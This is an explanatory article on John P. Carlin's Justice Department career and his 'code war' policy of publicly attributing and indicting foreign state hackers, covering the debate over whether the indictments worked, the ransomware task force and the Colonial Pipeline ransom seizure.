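# John P. Carlin on national security, cyber conflict and AI lab security

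## Who is John Carlin, and what does he mean by a "code war"?

John P. Carlin (born 1973) is an American lawyer who has spent much of his career in the US Department of Justice, working on computer crime, terrorism and espionage. He ran the department's National Security Division from 2014 to 2016, when it first brought criminal charges against a foreign state's military hackers. In 2018 he published *Dawn of the Code War*, which explains and defends the policy of bringing such charges. He now practices at the law firm Paul, Weiss, where his clients have included the AI company OpenAI.

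### Career

After Harvard Law School, Carlin became a federal prosecutor in Washington, D.C., and took more than 40 cases to verdict, according to the firm biography, Paul, Weiss' *John P. Carlin*. He prosecuted computer hacking from about 2004 to 2007, then became national coordinator of the Justice Department's Computer Hacking and Intellectual Property program, a network of specially trained prosecutors. There he could coordinate criminal hacking cases across the country, but he had no access to what the FBI's intelligence staff knew about foreign spies until he became senior counsel and chief of staff to the FBI director, Robert Mueller. In those posts he could influence the bureau's priorities but could not bring charges. From April 2014 to October 2016 he headed the National Security Division, where he supervised about 400 people and oversaw terrorism, espionage and state-hacking cases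 and the department's reviews of foreign investment, though the Attorney General made the final decision on the most sensitive charges.

Carlin joined the law firm Morrison & Foerster in 2017 and returned to government on January 20, 2021, as acting Deputy Attorney General, the Justice Department's second-ranking official. When Lisa Monaco took over that post in April, Carlin stayed on as her principal associate deputy until September 2022. He advised on major prosecutions and on priorities such as the response to ransomware, malicious software that locks victims' data until they pay. The following month he moved to another law firm, Paul, Weiss, where he advises companies.

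### Attribution, indictment and economic espionage

Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyberattack, and on whose behalf. Investigators may trace an intrusion to a person without learning whether he works for himself, a gang or a government. Carlin gave an example of attribution evidence in a talk published as the Federalist Society's *Book Review* (2019). One group of intrusions into US companies began at 9 a.m. Beijing time, dipped between noon and 1 p.m., picked up again until 6 p.m., and fell off at night, on weekends and on Chinese holidays. Carlin called this circumstantial evidence. It points to salaried staff in China, but prosecutors need much more evidence before they can name a person.

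An indictment is a formal criminal charge. A grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear prosecutors' evidence in private, issues one when it finds probable cause. The accused need not be in custody or even in the country. Kidwell's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* describes one such case: in August 2014 a Los Angeles grand jury indicted Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, over a scheme with Chinese military hackers. Prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed until the accused travels to a place where he will be arrested, or they can publish it immediately and make their evidence public. Carlin says that his division's hacking charges had to be provable beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than a grand jury applies. An indictment therefore carries more weight as attribution than a press statement does, although nobody tests the evidence in court unless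 the accused appears.

Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government or its companies. The United States distinguishes it from ordinary spying, in which governments steal one another's secrets to learn their plans and strengths. American agencies do this themselves and expect others to do the same. The US objects when a state uses its military or intelligence services to steal from private firms so that their competitors can profit. In one of Carlin's examples, Chinese officers took the design specifications of a pipe from Westinghouse the night before a Chinese partner was to lease it. In another, they took SolarWorld's pricing data, which he says helped Chinese rivals undercut the company. The theft of federal employees' files from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015, was far larger, but it counts as ordinary spying because the target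 was a government's own records. Since the hacking technique can be the same, a prosecutor who alleges economic espionage has to prove who was meant to benefit.

### The comparison with the Cold War

*Dawn of the Code War* (Carlin and Graff, 2018), which Carlin wrote with the national security journalist Garrett Graff, recounts some fifteen years of attacks on American networks from the perspective of the Justice Department and the FBI. In Security Boulevard's *The Dawn of the Code War, or 'The Blurred World War'* (2019), the security executive Monica Pal quotes Carlin's definition of a code war as a "complicated, multidimensional, international period of tension" that makes demands on both government and business. The term plays on the Cold War, but Carlin uses the comparison in a limited sense, to describe a long contest that stays below open war.

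Carlin adds that the United States is only in the "early stages" of the code war and that its leaders have not fully recognized that it has begun, as Miller reported in *New book by former DOJ national security chief...* (2018). The timing matters to his argument because the rules are still unsettled, and what governments tolerate now may become normal practice.

Carlin also stresses differences from the Cold War. The United States had one main adversary then, while its attackers online range from states to terrorists and lone criminals, and private companies own much of the network under attack. Intrusions are also easy to overlook. The Kirkus review of *Dawn of the Code War* paraphrases Carlin as writing that the US would have reacted swiftly if the Chinese army had driven up to a Boeing plant and loaded trucks with schematics. The image makes the scale of the theft vivid, but it is weaker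 as an argument, because foreign soldiers in an American factory would also be violating US territory and threatening lives.

### Four states, four mixtures of aims

Carlin calls the danger "blended" threats, and he distinguishes the four main state adversaries by what each one blends. China combines traditional espionage with theft for commercial gain, Russia combines criminals with government officers, and Iran and North Korea mix espionage with sabotage and attempts to influence opinion. Livelli (2019) describes this scheme in *Book Review*. He worked for Cylance, a security company that features in the book.

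The Russian cases show how hard it is to separate crime from intelligence work. The operator of GameOver Zeus, a botnet (a large group of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker), used it to rob banks and extort money, and it also collected intelligence in Ukraine. A hacker named Belan broke into Yahoo and earned money by redirecting its users' searches to an advertiser. According to the US charges, Russian intelligence was meanwhile directing him to target American defense officials.

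Iran and North Korea both used hacking to punish speech. Iranian hackers disabled computers at the Sands casino company in 2014 after its owner, Sheldon Adelson, talked about a nuclear strike on Iran. Later that year North Korea attacked Sony Pictures over *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. Carlin had to open a White House briefing for President Obama by summarizing the film's plot. The attackers wrecked computers and stole intellectual property, but Carlin thought the leak of executives' emails did the most harm, and that news organizations added to it by reprinting them. He saw Russia use the same method in the 2016 election.

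Classifying intrusions by their aims helps a government choose its response, but it is least useful when an intrusion is first discovered, because the aim may not be clear yet. Carlin discussed an example on *Episode 248* of The Cyberlaw Podcast with Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency and Homeland Security official. In 2008 hackers penetrated the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns, and Carlin took part in the meetings that warned them. Officials judged that the intruders wanted ordinary intelligence. Eight years later, the theft of files from the Democratic National Committee also looked like intelligence gathering until someone published them. When Baker asked why the warnings to the committee had stayed at such a low level, Carlin said he doubted that anyone had understood early on what the Russians intended.

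### From punishing attacks to preventing them

Carlin's core argument comes from counterterrorism. Before September 11, 2001, law enforcement and intelligence officials failed to share information adequately, and the National Security Division was one of the reforms that followed. Carlin says the division measured success by whether it stopped an attack before it happened, because a conviction afterward came too late for the people killed.

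He found that the government had not applied this lesson to hacking. As a young prosecutor he had worked with an FBI criminal squad, while an intelligence squad worked behind a secure door he never went through. Once in Mueller's office, he could watch on a giant screen as foreign hackers moved from a university's network into a corporation's and stole its files. He thought this was superb intelligence work but a failure of policy, because nobody was stopping the theft. Watching had made sense in the Cold War, when the FBI could follow a foreign agent for 15 or 20 years, learn his methods and feed him false information, but it made much less sense when American companies were losing more designs with every month of watching.

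Back at the Justice Department, Carlin helped copy the counterterrorism arrangement. The division trained prosecutors around the country in hacking law and in handling classified material, and the FBI instructed its field offices to share intelligence with them. Carlin told Baker that the effort began with no budget, so a few prosecutors flew in and went through the intelligence in what was basically a supply closet.

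The book's opening case shows what he hoped to gain. Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo living in Malaysia, stole customer data from an American retailer and demanded $500 in bitcoin. Carlin remarks in The Cipher Brief's *The Cyber War Is Upon Us* that many companies would have paid and said nothing. The retailer went to the government, which found that Ferizi had passed the data to Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State recruiter in Syria. Hussain had picked out military and government personnel and published their names and addresses as a kill list. Malaysia handed Ferizi over, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. An American strike killed Hussain.

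The parallel with terrorism is limited. The US arrested Ferizi and killed Hussain with a missile, but it can't use a missile on a Chinese officer and can rarely arrest him. To prevent the theft, it has to persuade his government that stealing will do China more harm than good, which is harder to achieve and much harder to measure. Carlin accepts that criminal law will not be the best tool in most cases. He therefore argues for what he calls a whole-of-government approach, which means choosing among or combining prosecution, sanctions, diplomacy, intelligence and military action against a single threat.

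### Why secrecy helped the attackers

Carlin says that until roughly 2011 he could not state publicly that China was stealing trade secrets by hacking, because the fact was classified. Companies could not weigh a risk nobody had told them about. Many victims also preferred to stay silent. One general counsel told him that his company expected to stay profitable for about five more years despite the theft, and would complain after that.

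Silence also affected the rules between states. Carlin compares this to property law, where an owner who lets people cross his lawn for long enough can lose the right to stop them, so he puts up a "No Trespass" sign. He told the Federalist Society audience that the 2014 charges against five Chinese officers were such a sign. The comparison is legally loose, since a custom binds states only when they follow it from a sense of legal obligation. It is still sound enough as policy, because a government that never protests will have trouble claiming later that everyone knew the rule.

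Carlin gives a fair account of the objections to going public. Senior intelligence officials told him that charges would make their work harder by teaching the hackers to hide better, but they backed him because the existing approach was failing. Livelli notes that Susan Rice, John Kerry and Obama each worried that prosecutions could spoil cooperation on matters such as climate change or nuclear proliferation. Carlin also grants that there was a case for keeping quiet in 2016, because a public announcement might have helped Russia if it wanted to undermine confidence in American democracy.

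### What he recommends

Carlin advises governments to find out who carried out an attack, say so publicly and impose consequences. In an interview for HSToday's *Cyber Bad Actors Must Know in 'Wild West' World That 'We Will Retaliate'*, he added that the US should announce in advance which conduct it will punish, such as spreading indiscriminate malware or undermining elections, and apply the rule to every country alike. It should retaliate "proportionately", by which he means that the attacker should lose more than it gained. International lawyers usually measure proportion against the victim's injury. If an attack does great damage but gains the attacker little, Carlin's test would permit only a mild response.

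Carlin is wary of answering hacking with hacking. The United States depends on its networks more than most of its adversaries do, so he would rather it respond using its strengths, which he thinks include the credibility of its courts. For elections, he told Miller he wanted paper backup ballots in every state and a "dead man's switch", a threat of retaliation announced beforehand with a mechanism to carry it out.

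The other half of Carlin's program is defense. He writes that Americans are living online in a "straw house", and that if they catch one wolf another will come along. The internet's designers built it for open communication, with little thought for security, and he fears that manufacturers are repeating the mistake with pacemakers and cars. In one case, 1.4 million Jeeps were recalled after a demonstration that hackers could reach the brakes and steering through the entertainment system. Carlin favors security by design, in which engineers build in protection before a product goes on sale. Household devices might carry a security label like an energy label, while products that can kill may need firmer rules. Livelli considers the straw house the best counterargument to Carlin's case for indictments. Carlin responds to this concern in the epilogue, where he says that the country needs a stronger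 house and also has to chase the wolf away.

### How reviewers received the book

Most reviewers recommended the book, especially to newcomers. Library Journal's review, *Dawn of the Code War*, praised its narrative as easy for lay readers to follow. Tran, a former Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent, gave it three out of four "trench coats" in *Book Review* and valued its account of how state hackers operate. Kirkus called it "smart if sometimes seemingly overwrought".

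Mark Peters, a retired Air Force officer, was less enthusiastic about *Dawn of the Code War* in his Air University review. He thought it a good starting point for beginners but saw little that specialists would not know from earlier histories by Thomas Rid, Gordon Corera and Fred Kaplan. His main complaint was that Carlin hardly appears in it. He pointed out that the chapter on the Russian hacker "Slavik" describes nothing Carlin did, and he hoped for a later book about Carlin's own experience. Judging by the interview with Baker, such a book could cover the supply closet, the US attorneys who declined the first case against Chinese officers, and David Hickton, the US attorney in Pittsburgh who took it.

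In *Book Review*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that often opposes government surveillance, Kyriakides praised the "intense clarity" of Carlin's history. She called public naming and prosecution necessary but not sufficient, and endorsed his demand for secure design. She did not discuss privacy, although Carlin wants companies to share more information about intrusions with the government, and that information can include customers' data.

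The sharpest criticism came from the Pakistani scholar Usman Chohan, in The Express Tribune's *Dawn of the code war*. He faulted the book for relying on public and secondary sources, which he linked to the Justice Department's clearance of the text, and for telling a "Captain America" story in which the United States only fights crime. He also argued that naming and shaming has limits and that Carlin names no Americans. Carlin can answer the criticism on commercial theft by distinguishing economic espionage from ordinary spying, which lets him condemn China without condemning American intelligence work. That distinction does not help him with sabotage, since journalists have long attributed Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, to the United States and Israel.

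## Does charging foreign state hackers with crimes work?

Carlin explained the reasoning behind the charges in "Detect, Disrupt, Deter", a 2016 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, published while he still ran the National Security Division. Wittes (2016), in *John Carlin Uses All the Tools*, quotes the passage on what each agency can contribute to Carlin's whole-of-government approach. The Treasury can impose sanctions, the US Trade Representative can open trade proceedings, the State Department can apply diplomatic pressure, the Defense Department can run cyber defense operations, and the Justice Department can prosecute.

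All of this starts with an investigation. Attackers work through anonymous accounts and rented or hijacked servers, so officials check the victim's evidence against what other agencies and private companies know, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Cybersecurity*. In a speech at Harvard Law School in December 2015, Carlin said the FBI had traced the Sony attack to North Korea within weeks, which allowed the United States to impose sanctions less than two months after the attack. An executive order of April 2015 lets the Treasury freeze the assets of hackers and of companies that knowingly use the trade secrets they steal. Reaching those companies matters because they may need American customers, even if the Chinese officer who stole the designs owns nothing in the United States.

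Carlin thinks a public charge hurts the attacker even without an arrest. A named hacker risks detention whenever he travels, and he loses the anonymity that made him useful to his employers.

The Sony case also shows that a government can attribute an attack and act on it without charging anyone. The FBI named no individual in 2014, and prosecutors did not charge a North Korean hacker until 2018. Hinck and Maurer (2020) explain in *Persistent Enforcement* that charges are harder to bring because much of what the government knows about foreign hackers comes from secret intelligence, which prosecutors often cannot use in open court. Carlin's case for attribution is therefore stronger than his case for indictment, and successful attribution does not by itself show that indictments work.

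### The charges against five Chinese officers

On May 19, 2014, the Justice Department announced charges against Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui, officers in Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The department's announcement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, lists five companies and a trade union as victims.

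| Victim | Its dealings with China at the time | What the hackers took, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, 2008 | Had just announced a partnership with a state-owned company | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about the deal |
| Westinghouse, 2010–11 | Was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned partner | Designs for pipes and their supports, and executives' emails about the partner |
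| U.S. Steel, 2010 | Was fighting trade cases involving Chinese steel companies | Names and descriptions of its computers, including those that controlled entry to its buildings |
| SolarWorld, 2012 | US officials had just found that Chinese rivals were selling solar products below fair value | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs and production, and its lawyers' advice |
| Allegheny Technologies, 2012 | Had both a joint venture and a trade dispute with a state-owned steel company | Login credentials for almost every employee |
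| United Steelworkers union, 2012 | Was publicly disputing Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy |

Much of the evidence that these thefts were economic espionage is their timing. The hackers targeted each victim when it was bargaining with Chinese companies, competing with them or opposing them in a trade dispute. Prosecutors also alleged a more direct link between Huang's military unit and a company that stood to gain. They said that between 2006 and at least 2009 the unit assigned him to do programming for the steel company that was in dispute with Allegheny. Part of the work was a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American companies.

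Of the 31 counts, only one alleges economic espionage and only one alleges trade secret theft. Most of the others allege computer crimes and identity theft. Of the victims, the union is the hardest to fit into Carlin's distinction between economic espionage and ordinary spying, because a government preparing for a trade dispute might want a union's emails for its own use.

China denied the accusations. It summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014). The officers stayed out of reach of US courts.

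### The Iranian bank attacks and Su Bin

In March 2016 the department unsealed charges against seven Iranians who worked for two companies affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Prosecutors accused them of flooding American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013, so that customers could not log in. One of the seven also allegedly broke into the control system of the Bowman Dam, a small dam north of New York City. Officials had blamed Iran in the press during the attacks, but the government had made no public accusation. According to Hinck and Maurer, the government brought the charges largely because the big banks wanted it to do something publicly. The charges came about three years after the attacks, too late to disrupt them, but they were a response to the victims, which is one of the purposes Carlin gives for such charges.

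Su Bin, the aviation businessman, was in Canada, where police arrested him in June 2014 at the request of the United States. He had helped military hackers in China choose which files to steal on the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter. He later agreed to go to the United States, pleaded guilty in March 2016 and received a 46-month prison sentence. The public hardly noticed the case, but Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the charges against the five officers, who were safe in China.

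### Did the charges produce the 2015 pledge?

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a competitive advantage. The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, made a similar commitment two months later. Many in Washington gave the indictment much of the credit. CSIS, a think tank, called the indictment "perhaps the most effective cyber-deterrent action ever taken by the U.S." in *Detect, Disrupt, Deter* (2016), its notice for a talk by Carlin.

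The order of events supports a more modest claim, that the charges may have helped but were not enough on their own. China made no commitment for sixteen months after the charges. In April 2015 Obama signed the sanctions order, and by late August the press was reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking. Just before Xi's visit, China arrested several hackers from a list the US government had supplied. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* attributes those arrests to the threat of sanctions, while granting that the indictments were part of the pressure.

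Carlin gave a similar account at the Aspen Security Forum in 2016, saying that policymakers credited prosecutions and sanctions together, and the April order in particular. "That changed China," he said, as Federal News Network reported. He went further at the same forum, calling public attribution the "only" way to deter state hackers, according to FedScoop's *DOJ official* (2016). The Chinese case does not support that claim, because Chinese companies also faced a financial threat between the naming of the hackers and China's pledge. Only the Chinese leadership could say how much the charges helped, but they probably did, because a threat of sanctions is more believable when the government has already shown that it can trace a theft to individual hackers.

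Security companies then reported a marked drop in Chinese theft from American firms. One of them, FireEye, dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. That fits the view that the charges had an effect, but Xi's campaign against corruption was also under way by then. The drop could also have come from hackers learning to hide better, since security companies can count only the intrusions they detect.

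### The case that the strategy failed

Jack Goldsmith, the Harvard law professor who had introduced Carlin's 2015 speech, became one of the policy's main critics. In *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) attribute the drop to better concealment and to Xi's crackdown on officials who hacked for private profit. They write that the strategy looks like "a magnificent failure" when judged on the public record and by its stated aims. Applying Carlin's own test of costs and benefits, they doubt that restricting a few officers' travel and possibly embarrassing them could ever persuade China's government to forgo untold billions of dollars in gains.

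Their evidence that the theft continued is uneven. They cite the 2017 charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for hacking that allegedly lasted until May of that year. Outside researchers had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, but prosecutors did not allege that the state was behind the thefts. They also cite the theft of passport numbers from the hotel company Marriott. Passport numbers are more useful to spies than to rival hotel companies, so the theft may well have been ordinary espionage, which the pledge did not cover.

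The charges of December 2018 are much better evidence that the pledge did not end the theft, whatever its effect on the volume. Prosecutors accused two men associated with the ministry of taking part in a twelve-year campaign in which hackers broke into firms that run other companies' computer systems. Two members of the US cabinet said that China had violated the pledge, and twelve allied governments joined in condemning it. Some researchers thought that the hacking had moved from the army to the ministry. In 2022 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* still listed commercial cyberespionage among the main points of contention between the two countries.

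Goldsmith and Williams also think charges can do harm, because a government that publishes its losses and then does little about them shows other states that it cannot or will not retaliate. They ask readers to imagine burglars stealing goods worth billions of dollars inside the United States while the authorities proudly indict a handful of them and try almost none. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, reportedly described the first charges as "speaking loudly and carrying a small stick".

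This objection applies more to how presidents carried out the strategy than to what Carlin proposed, which was to use charges and sanctions together. By the end of 2018 the United States had still not used its cyber sanctions against China over commercial theft. The Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had reportedly blocked a proposal to do so because he feared it would hurt the trade talks. Still, a strategy has a problem if governments are reluctant to use its strongest measure. They were reluctant because China mattered to American business, which was just as obvious in 2014.

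### Carlin's defense and the wider record

In 2015, a month after China's pledge, Carlin said in *Assistant Attorney General John P. Carlin Delivers Remarks* that it remained to be seen whether China would keep it. He argued that charges are worth bringing even if no defendant ever reaches a courtroom, because they deter would-be hackers, assure victims that the government is on their side, and help turn an expectation between states into a rule.

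Hinck and Maurer tested such claims against a larger set of cases. They counted at least 24 from 2014 onward, with charges against 93 foreigners. Seven of the cases were against Chinese hackers, seven against Iranians, six against Russians, three against Syrians and one against a North Korean. Only 6 percent of the people charged had been arrested. Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, compares his own narrower count of fifteen indictments with a database of 155 suspected state operations against American targets between 2005 and 2020. Some indictments cover several operations, but a state hacker's chance of facing charges is still low, and the chance of arrest is much lower.

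On deterrence, Hinck and Maurer side largely with the critics. They conclude that charges do not seem to cost foreign governments enough to make them stop. They part from Goldsmith and Williams over what else charges can do:

- Charges can settle an argument about who was responsible. Robert Mueller's 2018 indictments of Russian officers and internet trolls supported the intelligence agencies' findings on the 2016 election while President Trump was disputing them.
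- They allow police to arrest the freelancers whom intelligence services hire. Canada arrested Karim Baratov, who had helped Russian officers in the Yahoo breach, and an American court sentenced him to five years.
- They expose people and front companies. Boyusec disbanded about a month after the charges against its staff became public. After the United States, Britain and the Netherlands named a group of Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, private investigators used the names to find a vehicle registration list with 305 apparent colleagues.

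Hinck and Maurer call repeated disruption of hackers' work "persistent enforcement". This standard is easier to meet than deterrence and fits the evidence better. It leaves open how long the disruption lasts, since a hacker whose company closes can join another.

Individual hackers may also respond differently from the governments they serve. Nguyen (2022), in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, argues that charges without arrests can deter hackers who want status but tend not to deter those who want money. A salaried officer who hacks under orders may belong to neither group.

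Bringing charges carries risks beyond the harm to intelligence work that officials had warned Carlin about. Other governments may respond by charging American hackers. Once charges become routine, a decision not to bring them may also look like permission. Machtiger therefore wants the government to decide deliberately which combinations of hacker, aim and target should lead to an indictment, because foreign governments will otherwise struggle to work out the rule.

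### Technology theft and the scientists charged by mistake

At Aspen, Carlin said attacking private companies had been the "day job" of uniformed members of China's military. He wanted to penalize both the hackers and the companies that profited from their theft. In 2015 he said American trade officials were looking at whether the World Trade Organization could hear complaints about state-sponsored theft.

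The government's effort to stop technology theft also led to charges against scientists living in the United States. They had far more to lose from a mistaken charge than an officer in Shanghai, because they could be arrested and suspended from their jobs. Prosecutors accused Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist in Ohio, of misusing a restricted database on American dams and lying about it, but dropped the case in March 2015, shortly before her trial. Two months later FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, and accused him of sharing the design of an American laboratory device with contacts in China. Other physicists explained that the diagrams he had sent showed a different device, and prosecutors dropped that case in September. Civil-liberties and Asian American groups said that investigators had treated ordinary scientific contact as suspicious because the scientists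 were of Chinese descent.

Carlin headed the National Security Division throughout both cases, but that alone does not show that he approved them, because local US attorneys' offices brought them and neither defendant was charged with economic espionage. In 2016 the Deputy Attorney General, Sally Yates, told prosecutors to coordinate with Washington on any case touching on national security. That gave Carlin's division more control over such cases and more responsibility for any mistakes in them.

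Carlin had no official part in starting the China Initiative, the program against Chinese trade-secret theft that Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced in November 2018, two years after he left the division. Critics said it repeated the errors of 2015 on a larger scale, particularly in cases against academics who had not disclosed their Chinese ties. Matthew Olsen, then head of the division, ended it in February 2022. He said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that the program had fed a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Carlin was a senior official in the Deputy Attorney General's office at the time. That gave him an opportunity to influence the decision, but it doesn't show that he did.

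### How the United States has used such charges since 2025

The charges have spread well beyond commercial theft. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security and eight employees of i-Soon, a hacking contractor. Prosecutors said i-Soon billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. The victims across the cases included the US Treasury and critics of the Chinese government living in the United States.

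Hinck and Maurer found that until 2019, all American charges against Chinese hackers had involved economic espionage. Breaking into the Treasury is ordinary spying by Carlin's definition. Charging hackers for it makes the US position harder to state than it was in 2014, when the US complained that Chinese soldiers were stealing for companies.

Prosecutors still use sealed charges to catch people abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the United States' request. The United States accuses him of stealing Covid-19 research from American universities on the orders of Chinese state security. A grand jury had indicted him in November 2023, and prosecutors kept the indictment secret until he traveled.

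## What should companies and government do for each other?

Carlin's methods for dealing with foreign hackers all start with the government learning about an intrusion, which often only the victim can report. From 2014 on, he therefore offered companies a bargain in which they would report intrusions early and let investigators see the evidence, and the government would treat them as victims, share what it knew and act against the attacker.

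### The offer to companies

In *Acting Assistant Attorney General for National Security John P. Carlin Delivers Remarks*, Carlin (2014) wanted business and government to create an online equivalent of the yellow "Safe Haven" signs on shop doors, which marked places where children could get help. He recalled a policeman who visited his New York school and told the children to look for the signs and not to make eye contact with strangers. Carlin later thought it was crazy to blame victims for a glance, and he saw the same mistake in scolding people for reusing a password.

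Carlin's example of a good report came from counterterrorism. When Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas, placed large and unusual orders for chemicals, the chemical company and the shipping company both alerted the FBI. He received a life sentence for trying to build a bomb. Those two companies risked little by calling, but a hacked company may risk a great deal, and one that accuses a foreign state may lose its business in that country. Carlin compared victims who stay silent to shopkeepers who paid the mafia for "insurance". Each shop lost less by paying than by facing retaliation, but the combined payments made the gangs rich.

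Speaking to business leaders in Las Vegas in 2015, Carlin acknowledged other worries: bad publicity, long legal proceedings for employees, and doubts about whether officials would protect confidential information. He listed what the government could offer in return:

- It can compare an intrusion with others it has seen, which helps to identify the attacker and to warn the next target.
- It can ask foreign police to help find stolen data or a suspect.
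- It can share secret intelligence. The FBI had given companies more than three dozen classified briefings in the previous year, each tailored to an industry.
- It keeps specially trained prosecutors on call around the clock.

Carlin's division could treat a hacked company as a victim, but it could not stop a financial regulator from investigating the company or shareholders from suing it.

### What early cooperation did for Sony

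Sony Pictures reported the 2014 attack promptly and worked closely with the FBI, so investigators could examine the software that had wiped the company's computers. The FBI said the software resembled some that North Korea had used before. It publicly blamed North Korea on December 19, less than a month after the attack came to light, and sanctions followed in January. Firstpost's *Decision to name Sony culprit will be made carefully* (2015) quotes Carlin as saying that once officials knew who was responsible, their message to the attacker was "we're going to say you did it". In Government Technology's *U.S. Justice Department Creates Office to Combat Cyberattacks*, he called the attack a "catalyzing event" for the government's efforts to protect companies.

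The Sands casino company, attacked earlier that year, also reported promptly and worked with the FBI, yet a year passed before American intelligence officials publicly blamed Iran. Early reporting may be necessary for a quick attribution, but it doesn't guarantee one. The government also has to decide whether to name the attacker publicly, and Johnson (2016) reported Carlin's view that governments sometimes prefer to retaliate in secret.

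Carlin said both companies had told the department that going to the FBI was the right decision and had helped them through the crisis. That is encouraging, but it is a secondhand account from an official who was urging other companies to do the same. Cooperation could not retrieve the executives' emails once they were public, and it did not extend to Sony's decision to shelve *The Interview*. President Obama called that decision a mistake and said he wished the executives had spoken to him first (Tucker 2014, *Obama*).

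### The ransomware task force

By 2021 the most urgent problem was ransomware, which criminal gangs used against schools, hospitals and city governments. In April, in his last days as acting Deputy Attorney General, Carlin created the Ransomware and Digital Extortion Task Force. He wrote in a memo that 2020 was the worst year yet for such attacks and that the average demand was more than $100,000, according to TechTarget's *DOJ creates ransomware task force to combat digital extortion*. The task force brought together the FBI, the office that supports federal prosecutors around the country, and the department's criminal, civil and national security divisions. Its tasks included training, sharing leads and looking for links between gangs and foreign governments.

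Many of the gangs operated from countries that would not hand them over, so arrests would have reached few of them. Their servers and money were easier to reach, and the memo proposed taking down servers that spread ransomware and seizing the gangs' profits, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. The department had taken a similar approach in 2014, when it used criminal and civil court orders to take down the GameOver Zeus botnet, whose operators had caused an estimated $100 million in losses. The man who ran the botnet stayed free in Russia.

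Lisa Monaco, the new Deputy Attorney General, ordered that ransomware cases be tracked centrally. Her June 3 memo, the Justice Department's *Guidance Regarding Investigations and Cases Related to Ransomware and Digital Extortion* (2021), required prosecutors to notify Washington when they opened a case or when something significant changed in one. It applied the same rule to investigations of businesses that make ransomware possible, such as illegal marketplaces for stolen passwords, web hosts that ignore complaints, and cryptocurrency "mixers", which pool customers' coins to hide where they came from. Without a central record, an office in Ohio could be investigating a mixer that had handled the ransom in a Texas case, and neither office would know that their cases were connected.

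Carlin, by then Monaco's principal associate deputy, told the press that prosecutors could use the order to work their way up "to disrupt the whole chain" (Axios, *DOJ to treat ransomware attacks with similar priority as terrorism*, 2021). He said the department had used this model for terrorism but never for ransomware.

### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States, discovered that a gang called DarkSide had broken into its network. The company shut down part of its operations, and the next day it paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoins, worth $4.4 million. It also told the FBI quickly.

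Bitcoin transactions appear in a public ledger, so investigators could follow the ransom from one address to the next. They traced 63.7 bitcoins to an address for which the FBI held the private key, which works roughly like a password. On June 7 a judge in California authorized the seizure, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. The government recovered about 85 percent of the coins but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had dropped.

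Monaco thanked Colonial for its early report and said the seizure showed the value of notifying law enforcement. Carlin's contribution was organizational, since the FBI and prosecutors in California carried out the seizure and coordinated it through the task force he had set up. The department did not explain how the FBI had obtained the private key, so other victims could not assume that reporting as quickly would get their money back.

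### Following the money

In October 2021 Carlin told a conference of lawyers that the Justice Department would focus on the places where criminals convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money (Carlin (2021), *John Carlin on stepping up DOJ corporate enforcement*). He wanted cryptocurrency exchanges to check their customers' identities as banks do. He cited two recent results, the guilty plea of the operator of Helix, a mixer that had handled more than $300 million, and the Treasury's first sanctions on a cryptocurrency exchange, imposed for laundering ransom payments.

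The next day Monaco announced a National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, whose work included helping to recover ransoms (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Todd Blanche, a later Deputy Attorney General, disbanded the team in April 2025 and told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges and mixers for what their users did. This undid part of the policy Carlin had described, though prosecutors could still pursue the gangs.

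The FBI received 3,729 ransomware complaints in 2021, 2,385 in 2022 and 3,156 in 2024, and many victims never complain. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransom payments fell from a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023 to roughly $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. But the number of victims the gangs claimed to have hit rose by about half in 2025. Victims' growing refusal to pay made ransomware less profitable, and attacks on the gangs' servers and money may have done so too. Neither set of figures is evidence that the policy achieved Carlin's larger aim of preventing the attacks.

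### Companies that report their own violations

Export controls involve a similar exchange, except that the company reporting the problem may be the one that broke the law. These laws require permission to send certain technology abroad or to certain buyers. Investigators can have trouble finding an illegal sale because the evidence may be in the seller's records or in an office overseas.

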